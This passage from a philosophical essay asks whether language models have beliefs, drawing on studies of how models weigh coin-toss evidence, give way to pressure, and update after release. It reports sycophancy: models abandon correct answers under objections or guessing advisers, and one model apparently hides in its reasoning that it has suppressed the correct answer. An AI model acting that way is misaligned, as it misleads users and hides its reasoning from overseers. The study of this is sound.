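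Nine open-weight models, with between 8 and 397 billion weights, answered directly, without writing any reasoning. For them, 64 observations were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The results for four of the larger models show how much depended on the form of the evidence and on the question:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
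|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A model that revised its answers correctly would have a result of 64. A lower number means that new tosses changed the model's answer too much, and a higher number means that they changed it too little. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

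A simpler comparison leads to the same conclusion. The researchers chose cases where a record and a summary of 64 tosses had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own computers, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved equally far in both cases, but only on the question about the next toss.

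Some of these weights are averages over quite different kinds of answer. After a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B's estimate for the next 100 tosses repeated the proportion in the summary 74% of the time. In many of the other answers, it took the new tosses into account. Its weight of 100 therefore reflects a mixture of ignoring the evidence and using it, rather than one stubborn opinion, and a single degree of belief would describe that mixture poorly.

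### What happens when a model reasons first?

Three of the Qwen models did far better when they reasoned in writing before they answered. They then gave the same 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether the observations came as a record or as a summary. In nearly every case, they did this by writing down the old counts, adding the new ones, and working out the answer from the total.

The models sometimes miscounted, and their answers then usually followed the count they had written rather than the true one. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 183 pieces of reasoning by Qwen3.8-27B, the written count and the true count implied different answers, and the model followed its own count in 179 of them. This is good evidence that the written reasoning led to the answer. Stoljar and Zhang require inference in which the conclusion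 follows from what the thinker has already accepted, and these answers followed from the count the model had accepted even though it was wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave 64 observations a weight of 66, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. Gemini 4 Argon gave them a weight of 58 to 64, almost always without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, gave them a weight of 67 to 72 when they were presented as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. The poor results for open models that answer directly therefore don't carry over to the best current systems, at least on this task. Outsiders can't tell whether these three models count the tosses in some hidden step or get the weight right in a single pass through the network.

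The three models also distinguished between a probability of heads that a source had reported and one that the prompt told them to assume. They gave a source's report only about as much weight as one or two tosses, and quickly abandoned it when the coin behaved differently. They never abandoned a probability they had been told to assume. This is how a careful person treats testimony and supposition. Someone asked to assume that a coin is fair should keep assuming it after ten heads, but should not keep *believing* it regardless of the evidence. The smaller open models were less reliable at this, and on one of the two questions some of them also revised the assumed probability.

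All nine open models changed their answers in response to new coin tosses, though often by the wrong amount. Helton's test lets a believer use any skill she already has, and a model that writes down its counts is using such a skill, much as a person might keep a tally on paper. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, which bears on the separate question of whether such a change counts as the model's own change of mind.

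### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues suggest that these results occur because the open models, when they answer directly, keep no tally of the evidence behind an answer. On their account, the models reread the context and form a new estimate each time, and the weight of that estimate depends on what they pick up from the text. In a summary, the proportion is easy to pick up but the total is easy to overlook. A different question changes how the model rereads the text, so the weight changes even though the evidence is the same.

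In one experiment, researchers put an answer into a model without any text to support it. They recorded how the activations differ between a coin that mostly lands heads and one that mostly lands tails, then added this difference while the model processed a record with equal numbers of each. In two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the prediction changed as if the coin were biased. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the effect remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with more than 40% when the bias came from a real record. Replacing the new tosses with a short passage about a town library left the artificial prediction intact. The prediction was therefore stable until new evidence arrived, and then it mostly disappeared because no tosses in the text supported it.

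In another experiment, the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B process a record of 64 tosses, but blocked everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The network had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so it could have stored some running total there, but if it did, it made little use of it. The record's influence on the model's prediction fell to about a third, and the weight fell by slightly more.

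The explanation fits some models better than others. In Qwen3.8-27B, the artificial prediction survived new evidence at least as well as a natural one did. Most of this model's layers replace attention with a running state that they update as they read, which could be why, but Li and colleagues tested only one model of this kind in this way. Before running three of the larger models, they wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about what affects the weight were correct in five of the six cases they could check, but those about how these factors affect it were correct in only three of eight. All of their tests involve coins, so we don't yet know whether models handle evidence about, say, a patient's illness in the same way.

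If the explanation is broadly right, we might doubt that these models have any beliefs about the coin. As with the kidney patients, each answer may be a fresh calculation and not a lasting opinion, which should trouble a representationalist. An interpretationist should also be troubled, because to predict how the model will respond to new tosses, she needs to know how the evidence was written down, as well as the model's current estimate and how much evidence it has seen.

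But people forget their evidence too. Most of us couldn't say where we learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can't keep track of their reasons for everything they believe and would only clutter their minds if they tried. People also misjudge evidence in a similar way. Li and colleagues cite Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is. Three superb meals at a restaurant may make someone more confident in it than thirty good ones, even if the thirty are better evidence.

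A woman who has eaten at a restaurant forty times may not remember a single meal, but one bad dinner will hardly change her opinion of it, while it might well change the opinion of someone who has been there once. She has lost the evidence but kept some sense of how much there was. According to Li and colleagues, the models still have every toss in front of them but lack a lasting sense of how much evidence the tosses amount to. This makes their opinions easier to repair than hers, since they can count the tosses again, but it also makes their opinions depend on the text remaining available.

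The comparison applies only to what a model learns from its context. When a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, its context usually contains nothing to reread, because it learned this from training texts that are no longer available to it. Whatever makes that answer firm must be in the weights, just as whatever makes the woman's opinion of the restaurant firm must be in her memory. Li and colleagues did not test how firm such answers are.

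## Do models keep well-supported answers under pressure that brings no evidence?

We can test how firm an answer is by challenging it without giving any reason to change it. A woman who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will not switch to Sydney just because someone asks whether she is sure. If a frown, a compliment or a repeated question could each make her switch, we would doubt that she ever believed it was Canberra.

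Helton's Sheryl cannot stop thinking that the market is on Fridays, but a state can also fail to respond to evidence by changing too easily. If anything can overturn it, it will change when good evidence arrives, but it would have changed without that evidence too. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* therefore require a model's answers to stay fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence.

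A real user's objection is usually some evidence even when it comes without reasons, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose users object to 60% of an assistant's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection should then divide the assistant's odds on its answer by three. A credence of 0.99 would fall only to about 0.97, but a credence of 0.60 would fall to 0.33. A sensible assistant would keep the first answer and give up the second, so which answers a model abandons matters as well as how many.

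### Beliefs that should be hard to change

The American philosopher W. V. Quine described a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. The belief that a friend is at the café lies near the edge, and one phone call can change it. The belief that the Earth is round lies much further in. Someone who gave it up would need new explanations of time zones, satellites and eclipses, and would have to conclude that pilots and astronomers were all mistaken or lying. Quine thought we could in principle revise any belief, even a law of logic, but that we reasonably prefer changes that disturb less of the web.

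Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a different explanation in *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life. He thought we can doubt some things only if we don't doubt others. If I wonder whether I left my gloves on the train, I take it for granted that I have hands. He compared such propositions to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn. Nobody arrives at them by weighing evidence, because any evidence for them would be less certain than they are.

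Hinges can still change over time. Around 1950, Wittgenstein used the belief that nobody had ever been to the moon as an example of a certainty. Today most people are equally certain that astronauts have walked on it.

The central beliefs in Quine's web can meet Helton's revision requirement, since enough evidence would change them. A hinge that no evidence could change is harder to reconcile with this requirement, and Duncan Pritchard has argued that our commitment to hinges is not belief in the ordinary sense. A model without hinges might therefore still have beliefs. But if its answers about the shape of the Earth were as easy to change as its answers about where a friend is, it would be hard to see how they could belong to a web like Quine's.

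How often a model repeats an answer is a poor guide to how firm the answer is. *Illusions of Confidence?* reports that a model can answer a question with perfect consistency and still stop giving that answer under mild interference from the surrounding text. The paper's test with neighbouring facts resembles Quine's idea that beliefs form a web.

### Simple challenges

Models have often changed their answers when challenged without evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, on average, across ten models and seven tasks. The rate varies widely between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes tests of three small open models on questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. An objection with no content changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 10.7% of Mistral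 7B's, and 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's.

Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive, and a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges that bring no evidence cause regressive changes but do not correct wrong answers. The failure to correct wrong answers is easy to excuse, since such a challenge does not supply a missing fact, such as who won a prize in 1974. It is harder to excuse a model for abandoning correct answers that it had good grounds for.

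A model might still give up mainly the answers it was unsure of. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, using the seven models from their betting experiments. They asked questions about science, mathematics, computer code and general facts, measured the model's confidence in each answer, and then challenged it, for instance by saying that the answer was incorrect. A score of +1 meant that the model kept its answers more often the more confident it was, and −1 meant the reverse. The score doesn't measure how often a model gives way overall, so a model that often does can score as high as one that rarely does.

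Most scores were positive. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44, and its score on a set of hard science questions was slightly negative. Every model kept its correct answers more often than its incorrect ones, so the changes were not simply random, though the link between a model's confidence in an answer and whether it kept that answer was often weak.

Part of the looseness may come from how confidence is measured. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues calculated its confidence from token probabilities, and +0.64 when they asked the question repeatedly and counted how often it gave the same answer. The first score suggests that the model abandons its firmest beliefs first, while the second suggests that it tends to keep them. Before accepting the first result, we would need to know which measure, if either, captures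 how firmly the model holds its beliefs.

### Advice from someone who is only guessing

Researchers need a challenge of known strength to say exactly how far a model should move. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, devised such a challenge in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it which latitude a second model had chosen and how often that model was right. The second model did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy themselves.

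If an adviser who is right with probability *a* disagrees with a model whose confidence in its own answer is *c*, the model's new confidence should be

$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

This is below one half only when *c* is less than *a*. The model should therefore change its answer only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. If the adviser is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin, its opinion should make no difference. Gemma's actual behaviour was quite different when the researchers hid its first answer from it:

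| How often the adviser is right | Change the answer if confidence is below | Gemma usually changed it if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The top row is the clearest case of pressure without evidence. Gemma usually gave up an answer it was 75% confident in because an adviser who was only guessing disagreed. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule.

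Gemma kept its first answer much more often when it could see that answer, as a chatbot normally can. It changed its answer in 39% of the cases where the adviser disagreed, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer gave it no new information. The stronger tendency to keep the answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, so Gemma wasn't simply copying any answer it saw.

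Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain these results. They would expect a sycophantic model to overrate agreement as well as disagreement, but Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the weight it deserved. It also resisted changing its answer more when it was more confident. They propose that Gemma has two separate tendencies, to stay consistent with its earlier answer and to overreact to contradiction, and that both have little to do with where the city is.

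### Persuasion and long conversations

Persuasion usually includes reasons, but they may be bad or invented. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hateful language. They then tried to persuade the models of the wrong answer over up to four turns, using messages written by GPT-4o that relied on repetition, apparent logic, emotional appeals or claims to expertise.

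The researchers scored robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model went from right to wrong. On general facts, GPT-4o mini scored 84% with the basic messages, Llama 3.3 70B scored 45%, and the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 4%. Correct answers to medical questions were the hardest to defend, and even GPT-4o mini fell to 43% on them. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5 averaged 49% across the three subjects in its version with 7 billion weights and 33% in its version with 72 billion. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give in sooner.

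Some of these changes count less against attributing beliefs to the models than they seem to. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but a model with 3 billion weights may never have had a firm opinion about the same medical study. A model that accepts an invented statistic is also responding to apparent evidence, even if it is gullible. People who believe a false newspaper report still have beliefs. The small Llama's changes are harder to excuse this way, because 82.5% of them came after the first message.

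Changing one's mind on a contested question can be reasonable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and whether to help with risky requests, often choosing topics on which the two disagreed. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when the other model set out to persuade it by offering relevant information.

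Someone who changes their mind after debating whether it is ever right to lie to a friend might have listened well. Without knowing how good the arguments were, we can't tell whether 54.7% is too much change or about right. The figure does show that GPT-5's first answers to such questions are a poor guide to what it will say later.

The reading experiments are more worrying. After reading long texts from the opposing side, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to the questions, the changes became less common for some texts but not others, with no consistent pattern. They conclude that the general slant of the reading mattered more than specific information about the issue. A person who read a long conservative book might also become more conservative on subjects the book barely mentioned, but we would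 not usually say that evidence had persuaded her.

### Five facts that most people never question

Moral dilemmas lie far from the centre of most people's webs of belief. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose propositions nearer the centre: that the Earth is not flat, that the Apollo moon landings were real, that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They asked whether models treat any proposition as non-negotiable within a conversation. For this purpose, they count a model as believing a proposition if the model consistently asserts it, can justify it, and draws the right conclusions from it.

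The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026. They pressured the models without offering evidence about the Earth, the moon or Spain. They used personal pressure, such as appeals to friendship and trust, and general philosophical scepticism about whether a model that learned everything from text can know anything. They also criticised how the models argued and used small concessions to demand larger ones.

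All eight of the older models gave way to the personal appeals, typically within three to eight turns. The newer ones varied. In a supplement to a March 2026 version of the study, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five propositions. GPT-5.2 did not give way in 65 turns, but the smaller GPT-5 mini gave way on all five propositions. GPT-5.2 offered to reason from a flat Earth as a premise but would not assert it as a fact, which is the distinction between supposing something and believing it.

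The October 2026 version nevertheless describes ways of making even the resistant models give way. The two reports are compatible because the researchers moved to sceptical arguments when the personal appeals failed, and criticised the models' way of arguing when some models resisted those too. In one case described in the supplement itself, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and pressed it at length about the moon landings. It withdrew its confidence that they had happened and offered 50% to express that it was withholding judgement.

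Whether that counts as losing a belief depends partly on the definition. Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way if it either endorses the falsehood or suspends judgement about the truth. Suspending judgement is a familiar response to scepticism. David Hume could not answer his own sceptical arguments, but they seemed ridiculous to him after a few hours of dinner and backgammon with friends. We would not say that he had stopped believing that the backgammon table existed. The sceptical argument put to the model also can't show that the landings were fake, since it would undermine that claim just as much.

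G. E. Moore replied to sceptics that he was more certain that he had hands than that all the premises of their arguments were true. Coherence supports this reply when an argument is supposed to prove a belief false. If someone has a credence of 0.999 that the Earth is round, and certain premises together imply that it is flat, her credence that all those premises are true can be at most 0.001. She should reject the argument even if she can't find the mistake in it. Sokol and colleagues found that the models they tested lacked this kind of resistance. The newer models usually defended a fact by answering each objection, which left them with no defence when they ran out of answers.

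The study shows less about how often this happens. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation up to five times and stopped if a model gave way, so a single failure was enough to count against it. They acknowledge that they can't say how common failures are, or how many were endorsements rather than suspensions of judgement. An earlier version said that the order of the challenges made no difference, but the October version leaves that open. They also tested only one proposition per subject, so differences between, say, geography and mathematics may not hold for other propositions. All the conversations were in English.

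They also did not put people through the same conversations. They rely on philosophy and psychology for the claim that people protect their core beliefs, which is plausible for 2 + 2 = 4 but less so for the capital of a foreign country. People might also concede some odd claims to a patient opponent who could start again five times and needed to succeed only once.

### Giving way in speech but not in mind

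In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time. Many said afterwards that they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out, and people conformed much less when they could write their answers down privately. Participants had given wrong answers without believing them, so those answers don't show that they lacked beliefs about the lines.

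A language model has no perfect equivalent of a private answer, but Huang and colleagues came close. After each message from the persuader, they asked the model the original question separately, allowed only a yes or no, and left that exchange out of the rest of the conversation. They used these answers instead of the model's replies to the persuader. The answers still changed, so the models were doing more than replying politely. But the persuader's messages were still in the context, so the test was like questioning Asch's participants quietly with the others still in the room.

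Geng and colleagues also tested the models' actions, using tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its actions and 54.7% of its stated beliefs. This difference is modest, and it should have been much larger if GPT-5 had given way only in speech. Claude 4 Sonnet changed a larger share of its actions (40.0%) than of its stated beliefs (24.9%).

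Researchers can look inside a model, which Asch could not do with his participants. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a way to read off, at each layer, the answer a model would give if it stopped there. When a question came with a user's mistaken opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, unlike a person who sees the right line and keeps quiet. However, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) suggests that one small reasoning model probably suppresses its representation of the correct answer when it agrees with a user, and that its written reasoning does not show this. To suppress the correct answer, the model must have it in some form. Both findings may be right, since the papers used different models and methods.

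*BrokenMath* (2025) uses a model's behaviour to test whether it has sincerely accepted a falsehood. Models often try to prove a false theorem when users ask them to. The researchers also asked one small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and in 97.7% of cases it tried to do that too. It had evidently not come to believe the false theorems. It might have had no view about them, or it might have set its view aside to do as it was told.

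Three explanations of the models' behaviour are therefore available, and each fits some of the evidence:

- **Trained agreeableness.** People who rate answers tend to reward agreement, and *Not One Belief* cites earlier work that traces sycophancy partly to this. Training can also reduce the problem. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to resist persuasion, its robustness rose to 98.6%, though the same approach barely helped the Llama models.
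- **Deference to the user.** A model often has good reason to think that a user knows something it doesn't, for instance about her own work or about recent events. This could justify giving way on a doubtful date. It could not justify giving way on 2 + 2, or to an adviser who is only guessing.
- **No settled view.** This is plausible for the smallest models and for questions like whether waffles are better than eggs, where there may have been no opinion to abandon.

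Sokol and colleagues favour something like the third explanation even for the newest models in their study. They suspect that GPT-5.2 resisted because its developers had trained it to stick to well-known facts, and they take its failure with a friendly personality as a sign that its resistance didn't come from a stable view of the world. They admit that behaviour alone can't settle this. Another possible explanation for the failure is that trained agreeableness masked a belief, in Helton's sense, as padding masks the fragility of a glass. A shop assistant whose manager has told her never to contradict a customer will likewise agree to things she would dispute at home, without changing her beliefs.

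One observation in the supplement fits this reading better than the view that nothing lies behind the models' answers. Under pressure, Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false. When the user demanded that it repeat this plainly and without caveats, it refused, said its earlier replies had contradicted the scientific consensus, and defended evolution again. The user had given it no new evidence for evolution in the meantime, so whatever brought the right answer back must have survived the conversation in which the model gave it up.

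## Does it matter that a model stops learning when it is released?

Under pressure, Gemini 3 Pro stopped endorsing evolution, but it later endorsed it again without any new evidence. The conversation had not changed the model's weights, so it could still produce the right answer. But a model with unchanged weights can just as easily return to an outdated answer.

Suppose developers finish training a model in March, when Ruth Alder is mayor of a town. In May, Paul Cole defeats her in an election and takes office. In June, a resident called Irene asks the model who the mayor is, and it answers "Alder". She pastes in the official result and a report from a reliable newspaper. The model then answers "Cole", and it reasons correctly from this for the rest of the conversation. It addresses her letter about parking to Mayor Cole. When she asks about a planned bus lane, it replies that the plan may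 not survive because Cole campaigned against it. The next day, she asks who the mayor is in a new conversation, and the model again answers "Alder".

A similar problem arose when France called a snap election in the summer of 2024. Anthropic had trained its model only on data up to April, so the model could not give accurate information about the new date. One remedy is to make models hedge. In its *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), the standing instructions that come before each conversation, Anthropic tells the model to give its latest information about officeholders and note that it may be out of date. If a model says only that Alder was mayor in March, Cole's victory in May gives it no reason to retract that. The hard case is a model that simply says Alder is the mayor.

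### The argument from fixed weights

Irene's second conversation suggests an argument that a released model has no beliefs about the mayor, or about almost anything else:

1. A state is a belief only if its holder is able, with the mechanisms and skills she has now, to revise it when she has strong evidence against it.
2. If a language model has beliefs, they are in its weights.
3. The weights of a released model do not change while people use it.
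4. So a released model cannot revise the states that people call its beliefs.
5. So those states are not beliefs.

Step 1 is the revisability view, which Helton defends. She exempts claims that no possible evidence could count against, so the conclusion covers only claims that could turn out to be false. Those still include claims about who the mayor is and what the capital of France is.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager rely on step 2 when they argue that nothing a user writes can become a model's reason. Some engineers have made the same assumption. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes methods for updating a model's beliefs by changing the trained network, and examines whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it. On this approach, a developer could correct the model's opinion about the mayor, but Irene could not correct it by pasting in a newspaper report.

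Step 3 describes how companies normally run their products. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this practice to the cost and complexity of updating a network continually. Anthropic's *System Prompts* for its 2025 models instructed them to tell dissatisfied users that they could not "retain or learn from the current conversation".

Steps 4 and 5 are a reconstruction that combines Helton's requirement with claims that other people made, for other purposes, about models. Step 4 follows only if revising a belief requires changing the weights, and most of the replies are objections to that assumption.

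### Shanahan's version

Murray Shanahan also makes belief depend on updating, but his argument hardly depends on the weights being fixed. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Bob could check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone who knows, or arguing it out with his friends, but BOT can do none of these things. Shanahan grants that the underlying model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. If Alice remarked that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, she would be speaking figuratively.

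Shanahan writes that "nothing can count as a belief about the world we share" without the ability to update beliefs appropriately on evidence from that world. He adds that this is a condition for a system to have beliefs at all, not a test of any specific belief. Helton instead tests states one at a time, so Sheryl can lack a belief about the market and still have thousands of others. A system with one stubborn opinion could meet Shanahan's condition, but a system that could learn nothing from the world would have no beliefs about it.

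Retraining alone would not satisfy Shanahan. He imagines a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its language model to keep it accurate. He says the model inside would still only predict sequences of words, and if anything had a better claim to have beliefs, it would be the system as a whole. So if the developers of Irene's chatbot corrected its weights every night, step 3 of the fixed-weights argument would be false, but Shanahan would still deny that the model by itself had beliefs. A system with fixed weights, however, could come closer to meeting his standard if it looked things up. In the 2024 version of the paper, Shanahan called the word "belief" a little less misleading for a system that consults outside sources, because we could expect it to look for evidence and "change its mind".

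In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) discusses when the word "belief" is appropriate. He rejects some readers' interpretation of his view, that models are *just* predictors of the next token and therefore cannot have beliefs. He says the word was originally used for creatures that change what they say and do after finding something out. For example, we can ask a person to go and check whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot cannot walk over to the pot. He thinks we need less caution in using the word as developers add the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages and run code, and finally to control a robot. We need the most caution with the bare model, which is completely passive until someone builds it into something that acts.

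By this standard, Irene's chatbot is near the bottom of the scale if it has only the text she pastes in, and higher if it can open the town's website itself. But the pot example favours Shanahan, because anyone can look into a pot, while hardly anyone finds out who won an election by counting the ballots. Irene learned of Cole's victory by reading about it, and the model apparently got the information the same way.

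### Cappelen and Dever's reply

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever respond directly to Shanahan's claim about updating. They usually start from the observation that ChatGPT answers our questions and infer that it must have whatever answering questions requires. They admit that this method is less persuasive here, so they also dispute both parts of Shanahan's claim.

They first point out that many people are dogmatic and biased, and do not update appropriately. We call such people irrational, but we still say they have beliefs. This would be a good reply to someone who required believers to update *well*, but not to Helton, who requires only the ability to revise and can say that bias masks it. It may not answer Shanahan either, since his sentence also mentions an ability. According to the fixed-weights argument, a released model lacks the ability altogether, so examples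 of people who fail to use theirs cannot answer it.

Their other reply is that ChatGPT does update. They told it that a marble had been drawn at random from a bag of 1,000, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. It was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, that confidence fell to 0%. It then said the marble was "very likely" blue, when it should have been certain, but people make worse mistakes.

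Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT was finding out about marbles, not just receiving more text, because being told things is a way of encountering new facts. Text connects the model to the world, much as our senses connect us to it. They also argue that a believer doesn't need a second way of checking, such as touching something when we don't trust our eyes, because more testimony can settle a doubt about testimony. For example, if the model doubted Irene's newspaper, she could show it another one.

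This is persuasive about evidence, and it fits the election case better than Shanahan's pot example does. But the marbles are an easy case for anyone worried that a model's weights are fixed, because ChatGPT had no stored opinion about this bag. The bag first came up in that conversation, and ChatGPT formed a view from the user's first message and changed it after the second. In Irene's case, the model already has an opinion from training and has to set it aside. The passage on updating does not discuss whether such a change has to last or be stored in the weights.

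Elsewhere in the book, Cappelen and Dever illustrate a fallacy by quoting the writer Cal Newport, who dismisses ChatGPT partly because it has "no persistent state" and no memory of past conversations. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, they say, but it does not follow that it is *just* pigment in oil. Likewise, a model can be a text predictor without being just a text predictor. They are right about that, but Newport's remark about persistence is a separate objection. If beliefs have to last, a system in which nothing lasts lacks something that beliefs require, even if it is more than a text predictor.

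### Can something fixed change its mind?

Fixed weights can encode a disposition to revise, which is the most direct reply to step 4. The weights determine what the model will output in any context. Irene's model outputs "Alder" when its context contains no news, and the same weights produce "Cole" when the context includes the newspaper report, without any change by the developers.

Helton's account of ability fits this reply. She says that to find out whether someone can read Mandarin, we ask what that person would do in a range of situations if their overall psychology stayed much the same. Similarly, we can hold the model's weights fixed and ask what it would answer if a reliable newspaper, the town's website or a horoscope reported Cole's victory. If it changes its answer for the newspaper and the website but not for the horoscope, it seems able to revise its opinion. One lucky change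 would not be enough, just as guessing one translation correctly doesn't show that someone can read Mandarin.

Fixed weights need not stop a model from revising its opinions, as the case of an imaginary person who always follows Bayes' rule shows. Before she has any evidence, she has a credence in every proposition and a plan, which never changes, for how far each possible piece of evidence would move it. Her credence that Alder is mayor falls after the election because she applies this plan to new evidence. Even though the plan is fixed, we would say she can change her mind. The weights are a little like her plan, and the context is like her evidence.

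The reply leaves out the role of evidence in this comparison. Her credences follow from the plan and her evidence together. Likewise, if we say that Irene's model changed its mind when she pasted in the report, we have to count the context as part of what fixes its opinion, so the opinion was never wholly in the weights. The disposition to revise therefore saves the model from step 4 only if we deny step 2. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a related distinction between information in a model's weights, in its current prompt, and in logs and profiles outside the model. It explains that "stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

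Geng and colleagues' definition suits this view, since they count a model's belief as having shifted when its answers or actions with some added context differ from those without it. By that definition, Irene's model shifts from Alder to Cole. The definition is broad, because a request for a story in which Cole is mayor might change the answers too. On Cappelen and Dever's rough account, ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it. That account also needs to specify the conversation, because the model is inclined to say "Alder" in an empty conversation and "Cole" in Irene's.

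### A change that does not last

Even if the model changes its answer in the right way, the change is gone the next day. We normally expect someone who has learned who the mayor is to still know it tomorrow, but a belief does not seem to have to last that long.

Suppose a woman has amnesia so severe that she forgets anything new within minutes, though she remembers her life before the illness. She thinks that Alder is mayor. Her son shows her a newspaper report that Cole is now mayor. She is surprised, asks what went wrong with Alder's campaign, and wonders what Cole will do about the bus lane. After lunch, she mentions Mayor Alder. It would be natural to say that she believed Alder was mayor, briefly believed that Cole was, and then returned to her old belief because she forgot the news. It would be strange to say that her inability to keep new information has stopped her from believing,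 at any time since her illness, that Alder was mayor or that Paris is the capital of France.

The woman with amnesia changes her mind whenever she sees the newspaper, but she can't keep the change. Sheryl, by contrast, goes on thinking that the farmers' market takes place on Fridays even while she is standing in it on a Sunday. Helton's definition of revision doesn't require a change to last for any minimum time, and she means her view to cover passing judgements as well as settled opinions.

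Her requirement, as worded, also concerns only what a believer must be able to do when she *has* strong evidence against her belief. After lunch, the woman no longer has that evidence, because the paper is in another room and she remembers nothing about it, so she isn't ignoring evidence when she says "Alder". Irene's second conversation likewise contains no trace of the report, so the model's old answer there isn't a failure to respond to evidence. It would be one if the model said "Alder" while the newspaper report was still in the conversation.

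Helton could insist that the woman never revises her old belief and only loses sight of it for a few minutes. Helton would then have to say that a person with severe amnesia has hardly any beliefs about the world, even though that person can discuss it sensibly all morning. Helton accepts surprising verdicts, and this one would not conflict with her rule that a theory must leave *people in general* with many beliefs. But it is a much larger concession than denying that Sheryl's single odd opinion is a belief.

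The comparison between amnesia and a released model is closer than it may look, because this woman learned a great deal before her illness, as the model did before its release. A person who had never been able to form lasting memories would have little to believe. The comparison breaks down because the woman lives one life. At noon she thinks Cole is mayor and at two o'clock she thinks Alder is, never both at once. But while Irene is reading about Mayor Cole, the same model may be telling hundreds of her neighbours about Mayor Alder. Amnesia therefore helps us think about a single believer whose changes of mind don't last, but it gives us no reason to treat all the model's conversations as belonging to one believer.

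### Does the old answer survive underneath?

A critic could accept all this and still say that Irene's model never gave up its old opinion, and that the report only overrode it temporarily. The return of "Alder" the next day would then be evidence that the model had held that opinion all along.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a model's old answer survives when new information arrives. It compares the odds that a model gives to two answers before and after it sees evidence for one of them, and finds that

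$$\log(\text{new odds}) = w \times \log(\text{old odds}) + \text{push from the evidence}$$

The number *w* measures how much the old odds still count. On a set of arithmetic questions, it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. It was larger when the user stated the new value in a sentence than when a tool supplied it.

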